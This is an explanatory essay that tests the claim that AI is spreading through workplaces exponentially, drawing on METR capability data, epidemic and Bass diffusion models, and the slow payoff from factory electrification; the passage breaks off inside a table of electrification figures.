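# Is AI Spreading Through Workplaces Exponentially? Growth Curves, Past Technologies and Early Indicators

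## The claim that AI is spreading through workplaces like an epidemic

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many companies have begun to use large language models, which are computer programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can write prose, answer questions and produce code. Newer models also work as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users *diffusion*, and forecasts of AI's diffusion differ widely. Some writers expect AI to spread explosively, like an epidemic. Others expect a fast rise that then levels off, or a long delay between the first use of the tools and any large gain in output.

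The epidemic comparison reached its largest audience in February 2026 through an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing tools. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most thought them odd. About three weeks later, he writes, the world had changed. He says AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". According to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, the essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views.

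Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn the same comparison in a September 2025 blog post titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He recalled that in the early weeks of the pandemic, most politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility, even though anyone could foresee it by extending the curve of cases. He argued that commentators on AI make the same mistake when they conclude from models' current errors that the models will never matter much, despite a trend of several years in the other direction. He wrote mainly about AI's capabilities, whereas Shumer focused on its effect on jobs.

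Both men rely on the idea of exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant proportion in each period and so doubles at regular intervals. Suppose that one person in a company of 1,000 uses an AI tool in January and that the number of users doubles every month. By June there are 32 users, and most of the staff have noticed nothing. By October there are 512. The doubling must stop in November, because it would require 1,024 users. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that something growing by x percent a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and that ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold. Here x is a proportional rate. If the share of firms using AI rises from 20 to 25 percent, the growth rate is 25 percent, although the gain is only five percentage points. If a company added 50 users every month, all its staff would eventually use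 the tool, but the growth would be linear, unlike the early spread of an epidemic.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the argument has four steps:

- AI capability is growing exponentially.
- People outside the industry cannot see this, because they judge by old or free versions.
- Use at work follows capability.
- Workplaces will therefore change suddenly, and soon.

Shumer says outright that AI is becoming more capable. In the longer version on his website, *Something Big Is Happening*, he writes that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, citing METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. He says outsiders miss this growth because many people last tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024, when it often made things up, and because the free versions are more than a year behind the paid ones.

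He never argues that greater capability leads to wider use. He describes telling an AI what app he wants, leaving for four hours and returning to a finished product, then tells lawyers, accountants and doctors that they are about to have the same experience. He gives no figure for how many firms have bought or use these tools. Some of what he reports suggests that adoption is slow. A lawyer friend keeps finding reasons why AI will not work at his firm, and he writes that "most people at most companies are still ignoring this". His career advice depends on that lag, since early users have an advantage only while others hold back.

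On timing, Shumer repeats an estimate of one to five years from "the people building these systems", and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that span. Amodei himself expects AI to spread through the economy fast, but not instantly. Shumer writes that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 but will "take some time to ripple through the economy", and that "compliance, liability, and institutional inertia" will slow adoption in heavily regulated industries. These are large concessions, because the dispute is about how long adoption takes, and once he allows for a delay, the three weeks of 2020 are no guide to the pace.

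Schrittwieser argues that AI capability is growing and that commentators are failing to see it, but he too offers little argument linking this growth to workplaces. He called 2026 a pivotal year for the integration of AI into the economy, but the forecasts he listed in support were about performance: models would work through a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and a model would match human experts in many industries before the end of the year. People who share METR's chart of task lengths often leave out the same link. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that they tend to suggest AI may soon replace a large part of all knowledge workers, although the chart covers only software tasks.

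### Four quantities

The gap is easier to see with four quantities kept apart.

| Quantity | What it covers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What AI can do | Share of test tasks completed, length of tasks completed |
| Access | Who could use it | Subscriptions, company licences, permission to use it |
| Use | Who does use it, and how much | Share of firms or workers (breadth); hours, tasks or spending per user (depth) |
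| Outcomes | What changes in output or jobs | Output per hour, profits, employment |

Any one of these can rise sharply while the next stays flat. A bank could license a model for all 10,000 of its employees, taking access from zero to everyone in a day. A month later, 1,000 employees might have opened the tool, most of them to tidy up emails, and the bank might be approving the same number of loans per hour as before.

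Shumer's anecdotes come from the first three rows. The app that builds itself while he is away shows capability, and the $20-a-month subscription he recommends shows access. The managing partner of a law firm who spends hours a day with AI is an example of deep use by one person. The $1 trillion in market value that software companies lost in a single week reflects what investors expected to happen to those companies, before any change in their output. None of the examples is false, but together they give the impression of a single rising trend. Showing whether workplaces are changing exponentially would take figures over time for both use and outcomes, and the essay has neither.

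### How fast capability is growing

Shumer and Schrittwieser have strong evidence on capability itself. METR hires skilled programmers and other specialists and times them on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of each length. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length is the time a human expert needs, and that the AI itself usually finishes several times faster.

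*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could handle tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 (March 2023) reached 4 minutes, o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. On this measure, models could handle eight-hour tasks some months earlier than Schrittwieser predicted.

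The pace has also picked up. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Early in 2026 METR revised its estimate for the years since 2024 to about tenfold a year, the figure in the title of the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*. At that rate the horizon doubles in a little under four months. Professional forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that forecast already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

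*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the latest update, published on November 20, 2026. By then, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's time horizon chart had shown a doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

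The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving METR little evidence for an upper limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth is exponential in human hours, but successive doublings are not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes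 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that shows how much a newer generation of models can speed up a single task. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI tools, so it did not measure the gain over working without AI.

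AI's results are more uneven outside well-specified coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures OpenAI published from its own research teams, where agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

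The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's method with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' real work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short time for judging a growth rate, and critics have objected that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible for anyone. The difference in level is harder to dismiss, and METR itself gives reasons to expect one. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers start with no more background than a new hire, whereas most jobs depend on colleagues, context and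 results that no program can score.

### Why a tool does not spread like a virus

The first replies to Shumer came within days. John Coogan, co-host of the technology show TBPN, liked the advice to talk to friends outside the industry but hated the analogy. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he points out that Covid infections did not stay exponential. They followed a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponentially and flattens as fewer people are left to infect. He thinks AI can keep growing exponentially for a long time, but expects people to experience it in daily life as "a series of S curves", with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also doubts that it will reach everyone at once. Anyone could catch Covid, but his surgeon friend's patients still want a human to operate, and parents will not hand their children to a robot teacher.

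Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, replied in Fortune with *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right* (2026). They grant that AI completes complex tasks at record speed, but they object to the fear that the pandemic comparison evokes and to the picture of AI as something that happens to people. They argue that people choose AI and direct it in plain English. Their objection concerns tone and agency more than growth rates, and a tool that people choose freely can still spread very fast. But choice does introduce delay, and the remedies they propose, such as a tax credit for firms that train their workers in AI, make sense only if adoption needs help.

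Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, describes Covid in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* as "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to pass through markets, procurement, regulation and liability rules. Unlike a virus, a workplace tool also needs people to learn how to use it. Pavón adds that a founder who tests AI tools for a living is about the least representative user there is, and that Shumer's company gains from a sense of urgency.

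Of the three hurdles, purchase is the lowest, since an individual can subscribe for $20 a month. An employee who pays out of pocket may not wait for permission either, so AI could plausibly spread quickly among individuals even where companies move slowly. Permission is a bigger hurdle for a firm that wants to connect AI to its client files or accounts, because someone has to answer for a leak or a mistake. Learning takes the longest, going by Shumer's advice to experiment for an hour every day for six months. That is about 180 hours per person, or roughly a month of full-time work, before a firm has changed any of its procedures.

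The events of 2020 support Shumer's argument in one respect, because they showed that organizations can change abruptly when something forces all of them at once. Few people had caught the virus when governments and employers closed offices that March, yet whole companies took up remote work within days. Nothing yet forces firms to adopt AI in that way, though fear of a faster competitor might eventually.

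OpenAI faces as few hurdles to adopting AI as any company. Its researchers have the newest models, permission to use them and strong reasons to learn, and they run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Yet in *Research acceleration* (2026), the company expects its overall progress to lag behind the growth in code written and experiments run, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

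## What exponential, logistic and delayed growth each predict

### Why epidemics slow down

Coogan's point that Covid infections followed a logistic curve applies to epidemics in general, and the simplest model of contagion, the susceptible-infected model, shows why. It divides a population into people who have an infection and people who can still catch it, and it assumes that nobody recovers. That assumption is wrong for most diseases, but it suits a better product that everyone ends up using, according to the MIT lecture slides *Diffusion through Networks and Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022).

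In the same company of 1,000 people, suppose each user of the AI tool shows it to one randomly chosen colleague a month, and everyone who sees it adopts it. When there are ten users, nearly every demonstration reaches someone new, so the number of users almost doubles in a month. When there are 500, about half of the demonstrations reach people who already use the tool, so the number can grow by 50 percent at most. When there are 900, only about a tenth reach someone new, so it can grow by 10 percent at most.

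In symbols, let A be the share of the population that has adopted, K the ceiling, and r the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost nobody has adopted. The fraction of eventual adopters still to come is 1 − A/K, and only contacts with them count, so

growth rate of A = r × (1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation. When K is 100 percent, it is also the equation of the susceptible-infected model, as described in the Institute for Disease Modeling's *SI and SIS models*.

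Plotting the growth rate against the share already reached can distinguish logistic from exponential growth. The right-hand side of the logistic equation equals r − (r/K) × A, so the logistic plot is a straight line that starts near r, drops to half of r when adoption is halfway to its ceiling, and reaches zero at the ceiling. The exponential plot is flat because the growth rate stays at r however large the share becomes.

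King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer* that exponential growth can look slow at first. The company had only 32 users after five months of doubling, so Shumer is right at least that a low share of firms using AI today would not be evidence against a very high share soon.

Many epidemics, however, do not grow exponentially even at the start. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) use an equation in which new cases per day are proportional to the total so far, raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and a power of 0 gives the same number of new cases every day. They estimate this power at above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, about 0.6 on average for Ebola in West African districts and about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan. At the growth rate in their simulations, 0.4 a day, lowering the power from 1 to 0.96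 reduces the size of an outbreak that began with one case from about 163,000 cases to about 18,000 after 30 days. Their explanations for slower growth include changes in behaviour and people mixing mostly with their neighbours. Firms probably learn mostly from others in their own industry too, which would slow the spread of AI in the same way.

Early growth can also overstate later growth because the most active people are the first to catch and pass on an infection. Wolitzky's slides give a formula for this effect. If half of a population would each infect one other person and half would each infect three, the average is two, but the epidemic at first grows as though it were 2.5. Startups and software teams, which often talk about new tools, may have the same effect on early AI adoption.

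Firms can also drop a tool and later take it up again, as people recover from a cold and can then catch another. In the Institute for Disease Modeling's model of such infections, the infected share levels off when new infections only replace recoveries. If each firm using AI would bring in 0.6 other firms a year when almost no others use it yet, and 30 percent of the firms using it drop it each year, adoption settles at 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent, even if every firm has some use for it.

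### The Bass model

People also buy things that nobody around them has. The marketing scholar Frank Bass allowed for this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a model of first purchases against the sales of eleven consumer durables and went on to forecast sales of colour televisions. With F as the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the model is

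new adopters per year = (1 − F) × (p + q × F)

The first bracket is the people still to adopt. Each year a fraction p of them, the *coefficient of innovation*, adopt for reasons unrelated to earlier adopters, such as an advertisement. A further fraction, q × F, adopt because they have come across someone who already has the product, where q is the *coefficient of imitation*. When p is zero, the Bass model is the susceptible-infected model. When p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, so there is no S-curve. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as an example in *The Bass Model*.

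Wolitzky gives typical estimates of about 0.03 for p and 0.4 for q, with time in years, but advises treating both with great caution. At those values, 4 percent of eventual adopters have the product after one year, 16 percent after three, 46 percent after six and 84 percent after ten. The growth rate falls from 140 percent in the second year to 56 percent in the fourth, when three quarters of eventual adopters have still not adopted. A sharp early slowdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that adoption is near its ceiling. The first adopters come mostly from p, which makes growth look very fast while the total is tiny, but this effect fades as the total rises.

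A company that orders its staff to use AI is trying to raise p, as Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, did when he told employees that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation. The programmer Kent Beck replied that people instead take up a tool when they see others like themselves using it. In the model's terms, he expects adoption to depend mainly on q. He thinks AI will take about a decade to spread through programming, while friends of his expect 18 months. His main evidence is the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers in the 1930s and 1940s, the most famous case in the study of diffusion. But economists have another explanation for the corn's spread that does not require farmers to copy each other.

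### S-curves without contagion

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) studied why some parts of the United States adopted hybrid seed much earlier and faster than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and each smaller farming district, and described each area's history with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it proceeded and where it levelled off. He explained the differences in speed and ceiling largely by profit. Where the new seed raised earnings more, farmers switched faster and a larger share eventually switched. Griliches (1960) found the same S-shape for farm machines such as corn pickers and pickup balers. Much later, he noted that he had used a logistic curve in which time is "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises with the calendar and nothing in the formula represents one farmer persuading another. Wolitzky's slides,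 however, present the same corn data as a sign of word of mouth.

Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways fell between the two accounts. It kept the idea that firms imitate each other, but found that they did so faster when an innovation was more profitable and required a smaller investment. By the time Geroski surveyed the field in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, the S-curve was its main established fact. The usual explanation was the epidemic model, in which a lack of information about a technology holds people back. The leading rival in his survey is the *probit model*, in which firms want to adopt at different times because their goals and abilities differ. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* traces the idea that differences among adopters produce S-curves to a 1969 paper by Paul David that long went unpublished.

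In the rival account, adoption can follow an S-curve even if firms pay no attention to one another. Suppose that 1,000 firms must each spend money on training, data and security before an AI system is useful to them. Their costs follow a bell curve with an average of $100,000, and about two thirds fall between $70,000 and $130,000. Every firm knows all about AI and adopts it as soon as the benefit exceeds its own cost. As models improve, the benefit to each firm rises by $30,000 a year. When it reaches $40,000, only the 2 percent of firms with the lowest costs adopt. Total adoption then reaches 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent over the next four years.

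Under contagion, the pace of adoption depends on how many firms already use AI, and a better model speeds it up only if it makes users more persuasive. Under the threshold account, a single release could cause a sudden jump. If a new model had raised the benefit from $70,000 to $130,000 within one year, adoption would have gone from 16 to 84 percent in that year. This is probably a better argument for sudden change than the comparison with Covid, because AI models do improve in large steps. But adoption would have stopped at 16 percent if the benefit had stayed at $70,000, or if the cost of installing better models safely had risen as much as the benefit. A chart of the share of firms using AI looks much the same under both accounts, so finding out which is right requires asking firms why they have or have not adopted it.

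### A worked example

Exponential and logistic growth are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose that 4 percent of firms use AI and that this share would double every year if nothing held it back. Exponential growth would bring it to 8 percent after one year. Under logistic growth with a ceiling of K, a share A grows by a factor of 2K/(K + A) over the year. With a 90 percent ceiling, the share would reach 4 × 180/94, or about 7.7 percent.

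| Path | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4% | 8.0% | 32% | 128% (impossible) |
| Logistic, 90% ceiling | 4% | 7.7% | 24% | 54% |
| Logistic, 30% ceiling | 4% | 7.1% | 17% | 25% |

After a year, the three paths are within one percentage point of each other. A survey of 1,000 firms that found 8 percent using AI would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, too wide to tell the paths apart. After five years, one path has most firms still not using AI if the ceiling is 30 percent, another has just over half using it, and the exponential no longer holds.

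The table treats the starting growth rate as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it from the same few readings, which makes the problem harder. Suppose a survey with no error finds 7.1 percent after one year. That reading fits the logistic curve with a 30 percent ceiling, which reaches 25 percent in year five. It fits equally well a logistic curve with a 90 percent ceiling and a slightly slower start, which reaches 44 percent, and exponential growth of 76 percent a year, which reaches 68 percent.

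Gains in percentage points can also mislead. On the path with the 90 percent ceiling, the share rises by 3.7 points in the first year and 15.4 in the fifth, and the gain grows every year. Over the same period, the growth rate falls from 91 to 40 percent. A journalist could truthfully report in the fifth year that more firms had adopted AI than in any previous year, and readers might take this for exponential growth even though the growth rate had more than halved.

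### Why early figures cannot fix the ceiling

The straight-line test gives very unreliable estimates of the ceiling when the data are early. The test draws a line through growth rates measured at a few points and takes the ceiling to be the level where the line reaches zero. On the path with the 90 percent ceiling, the first three yearly readings are 4, 7.7 and 14.1 percent. A middle reading half a point too high, at 8.2, would put the estimated ceiling below 30 percent. If the reading were half a point too low, at 7.2, the growth rate would appear to be rising and the line would give no ceiling.

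Marketing researchers ran into this problem with ordinary products. In 1997 Van Den Bulte and Lilien reported, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, that the ceiling estimated from a Bass model is often close to the total number of adopters by the last period observed. They also found that the estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as researchers add later data. The later paper *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* finds that the estimates can drift the opposite way, depending on how lopsided the curve is. An analyst therefore cannot simply correct for a known bias.

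Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn recommend estimating only p and q from sales data and taking the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. They also warn of a *success bias*. Researchers mostly have data on products that caught on, so forecasts based on figures from past products tend to be too favourable.

Forecasts for AI often assume a ceiling. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, project the exposure of 236 occupations to AI agents in five American technology regions up to 2030. They use logistic curves with ceilings of 92 percent for the San Francisco Bay Area, 85 percent for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 78 percent for New York. They set the ceilings from evidence such as patents, venture capital and the mix of local industries, because nobody has observed a region where agent adoption has levelled off. Their Bay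 Area curve is already at about 75 percent at the start of 2026. Their projection that 93 percent of the occupations there will pass the threshold for moderate risk by 2030 therefore depends partly on numbers they chose.

Epidemiologists had the same trouble in 2020, even with much better data, daily counts and a good idea of how the virus spread. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model with a lockdown to Spain's figures up to March 29, about two weeks after strict confinement began. The curve of active cases was already bending, but the model gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures then in force would bring a peak. The range of likely outcomes ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The government tightened the lockdown the next day, and the peak came around April 18. Because the measures had changed, the peak does not show that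 the forecast was wrong.

Forecasts of AI adoption by firms are uncertain for the same reason as epidemic forecasts. In the model of Castro and colleagues, the curve bends when the epidemic is about to stop, but also when it is only changing from one exponential rate to a slower one, and for a while the two look alike. This problem remained even with error-free data. The researchers generated such data for an outbreak that the lockdown would never control, and the fitted model still gave a 3 percent chance that the lockdown would succeed.

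Studies of other outbreaks give similar results. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that ten days of data were not enough to distinguish exponential from slower growth, while 20 days clearly showed slower growth. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. These results suggest that researchers will know roughly where AI adoption levels off only at about the time it has begun to do so.

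### Plateaus that came too early

Some writers on AI have made the opposite mistake, reading a bend in the curve as the start of a plateau. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point, after which gains in hours begin to shrink, had come eight months earlier, on June 6, 2025.

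In their second model, growth can look exponential and still be about to end. They treat an AI system's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for *reasoning*, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves with staggered midpoints are multiplied, the product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. They put the midpoint for the underlying models at November 21, 2024, and projected the one for reasoning at June 6, 2026. The projected capability stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and flattens afterwards.

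Later results count against both fits. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was below the roughly three hours that GPT-5 reached in August, so the first fit implies a ceiling of less than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. That estimate is too uncertain to be decisive alone, but METR's November update still found some capabilities improving exponentially, and the plateau predicted after July had not appeared.

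The method probably explains part of the error. Ge and colleagues fitted their first curve to the horizons in hours, so the few most recent models, which have by far the longest horizons, dominate the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight. Van Den Bulte and Lilien's work on ceilings would also lead one to expect an S-curve that bends near the latest data. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, listed as a key limitation that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, and asked for a comparison with later results.

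One of their claims survives, which is that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs take over from old ones. This claim is harder to test because a defender of the model can always attribute continued growth to another S-curve that the model left out.

### Ceilings that rise

If better AI can do work that older models could not, the ceiling on adoption rises. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models this with an equation in which each technology grows logistically towards its own ceiling, and the ceiling rises as related technologies develop. The result is a series of S-curves, with growth resuming after each plateau. One example in the paper is computer chips, where clock speeds levelled off but the number of transistors kept rising because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip. Roman and Bertolotti warn that too much investment can turn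 this process into booms and busts.

In the invented case above, suppose that chatbots have a ceiling of 30 percent of firms, and that after three years, with adoption at 17 percent, reliable agents raise that ceiling to 90 percent. The growth rate then rises from 45 percent in the third year to 69 percent in the fourth, instead of falling to 29 percent, and adoption reaches 43 percent after five years instead of 25. Neither steady exponential growth nor a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling produces a rising growth rate, so a rise suggests that something outside the curve has changed, such as a better product, a lower price or different wording in the survey question.

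If repeated often enough, such steps could keep a quantity growing roughly exponentially for a long time, as they have for computer chips. A share of firms cannot keep growing this way because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Shares, spending and results

Once 90 percent of firms pay for AI, that share can hardly grow, but each firm can keep spending more. If the average firm spends $1,000 a year and doubles it every year, total spending grows exponentially while the share of firms stays flat. People who cite one trend to dispute the other are confusing how many firms use AI with how heavily each firm uses it. Spending eventually reaches a limit too. A firm that spends 0.1 percent of its payroll on AI would, after ten doublings, spend about as much on AI as on its whole staff, so it would have to cut staff, earn much more or stop doubling.

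Logistic growth and a delayed payoff are also compatible, because the first describes use and the second describes results. On the path with the 90 percent ceiling, suppose that all firms are the same size and that each produces 10 percent more, but only four years after it adopts AI. In year five, 54 percent of firms use AI, but only the 7.7 percent that had adopted it by the end of the first year have gained anything, so total output is up by 0.8 percent. By year nine it is up by 5.4 percent. Someone judging AI in year five could conclude from output alone that it does not work, or from adoption alone that it had already transformed the economy.

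Delayed productivity gains could also accompany exponential growth in use, because the delay doesn't indicate the shape of the adoption curve. Measured productivity may even dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026), a consultant's framework for valuing AI projects, assumes that firms bear the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and gain the value over 24 to 42 months. Barr chose those figures to match the J-curve idea rather than measuring them in firms, so the true delay might be much shorter or longer.

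### Signs to look for in the data

Each path should leave traces in four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Exponential growth | Logistic curve | Delayed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of use | Constant | Falls steadily as the share rises | Could follow either pattern |
| Spread beyond the first sectors | Later sectors grow as fast as the first ones did | First sectors level off, then the later ones, some at lower ceilings | Wide use in many sectors before results appear in most |
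| Depth of use in the typical firm | Doubles at regular intervals | Rises, then settles | Stays light until firms reorganize their work |
| Gap between use and results | Small, if change is to be sudden | Small, with both levelling off together | Wide for years, then narrowing |

The proportional growth rate is the most direct evidence, provided it covers enough years. A fall in this rate rules out steady exponential growth but gives little information about the height of the ceiling. In the Bass model, the rate falls early, even when most eventual adopters have yet to adopt.

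Sector figures help because one industry alone can drive national growth for a while. If software companies make up 5 percent of firms and their use of AI rises from 40 to 80 percent in a year while all other firms stay at 2 percent, the national share rises from 3.9 to 5.9 percent. That is growth of about 50 percent with no spread outside software. Software companies could not repeat that growth, because they have at most 20 points left to gain. If AI is spreading as an epidemic would, hospitals, builders and shops should begin to show the same rise in use that software companies had a few years earlier.

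The median firm, the one in the middle when all are ranked by use, shows more than the average does about how deeply a typical firm uses AI. If 100 firms each spend $1,000 on AI and one raises its spending to $101,000, the average doubles but the median stays at $1,000. Median figures are also more relevant than totals to Shumer's claim, which is about what will happen in ordinary workplaces.

The gap between use and results is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a wide gap in an early year fits both a long delay and a tool that never improves results. If the benefits are only delayed, early adopters should begin to outperform similar firms that adopted later, and their lead should grow with the years since adoption. If the tool does little, early adopters should perform about the same as similar firms, however long they have used it.

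## How long electricity and computers took to pay off

The best-known case of a delayed payoff is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machinery on it in 1883. Manufacturing output per hour did not start growing much faster until after the First World War. Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, and economists now apply the same explanation to AI.

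### How a steam factory worked

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses engineering journals of the time to reconstruct the change. In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned a *line shaft*, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts alongside it, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. In a building with several floors, the belts passed through holes in the ceilings, which let fires spread.

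This system determined the layout of the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if the work had to travel back and forth between them. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. By contemporary estimates, just turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oilers, and the machine operators spent much of their time filling oilers and shortening stretched belts.

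### One motor, then many

Factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and leaving the shafts, belts and machines where they were. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The switch was fairly simple because only the power source changed, and it let the mill draw cheap power from a dam some distance away.

The next step was *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could now stop one department while the others ran. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of costs. Owners who put up new buildings gained more. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six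 wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from one central shaft.

The last step was *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas the machines in a group rarely peaked together. Unit drive was therefore usually more expensive to install, and it saved little power. Devine puts the total cost of driving machinery at less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth.

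The large gains came from what owners could do once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes through space that belts had filled, and extend a building without hanging new shafts. Workshops became brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of every machine in the room. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up heavy shafting, so firms could build light single-storey plants where materials moved in a line.

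In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized the results that manufacturers had reported at engineering meetings after switching to electric motors. Output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These manufacturers had chosen to convert and were willing to talk about it, so their gains were probably larger than average. But the gains explain why owners paid for a system that saved so little power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told Crocker that he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

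### When the share rose and when productivity did

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives horsepower figures that show how fast electric motors replaced steam and water power. The growth rates in this table are yearly averages over the ten years before each date, calculated from these figures.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Growth rate of that share | Growth rate of output per hour |
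|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 33% a year | 1.4% a year |
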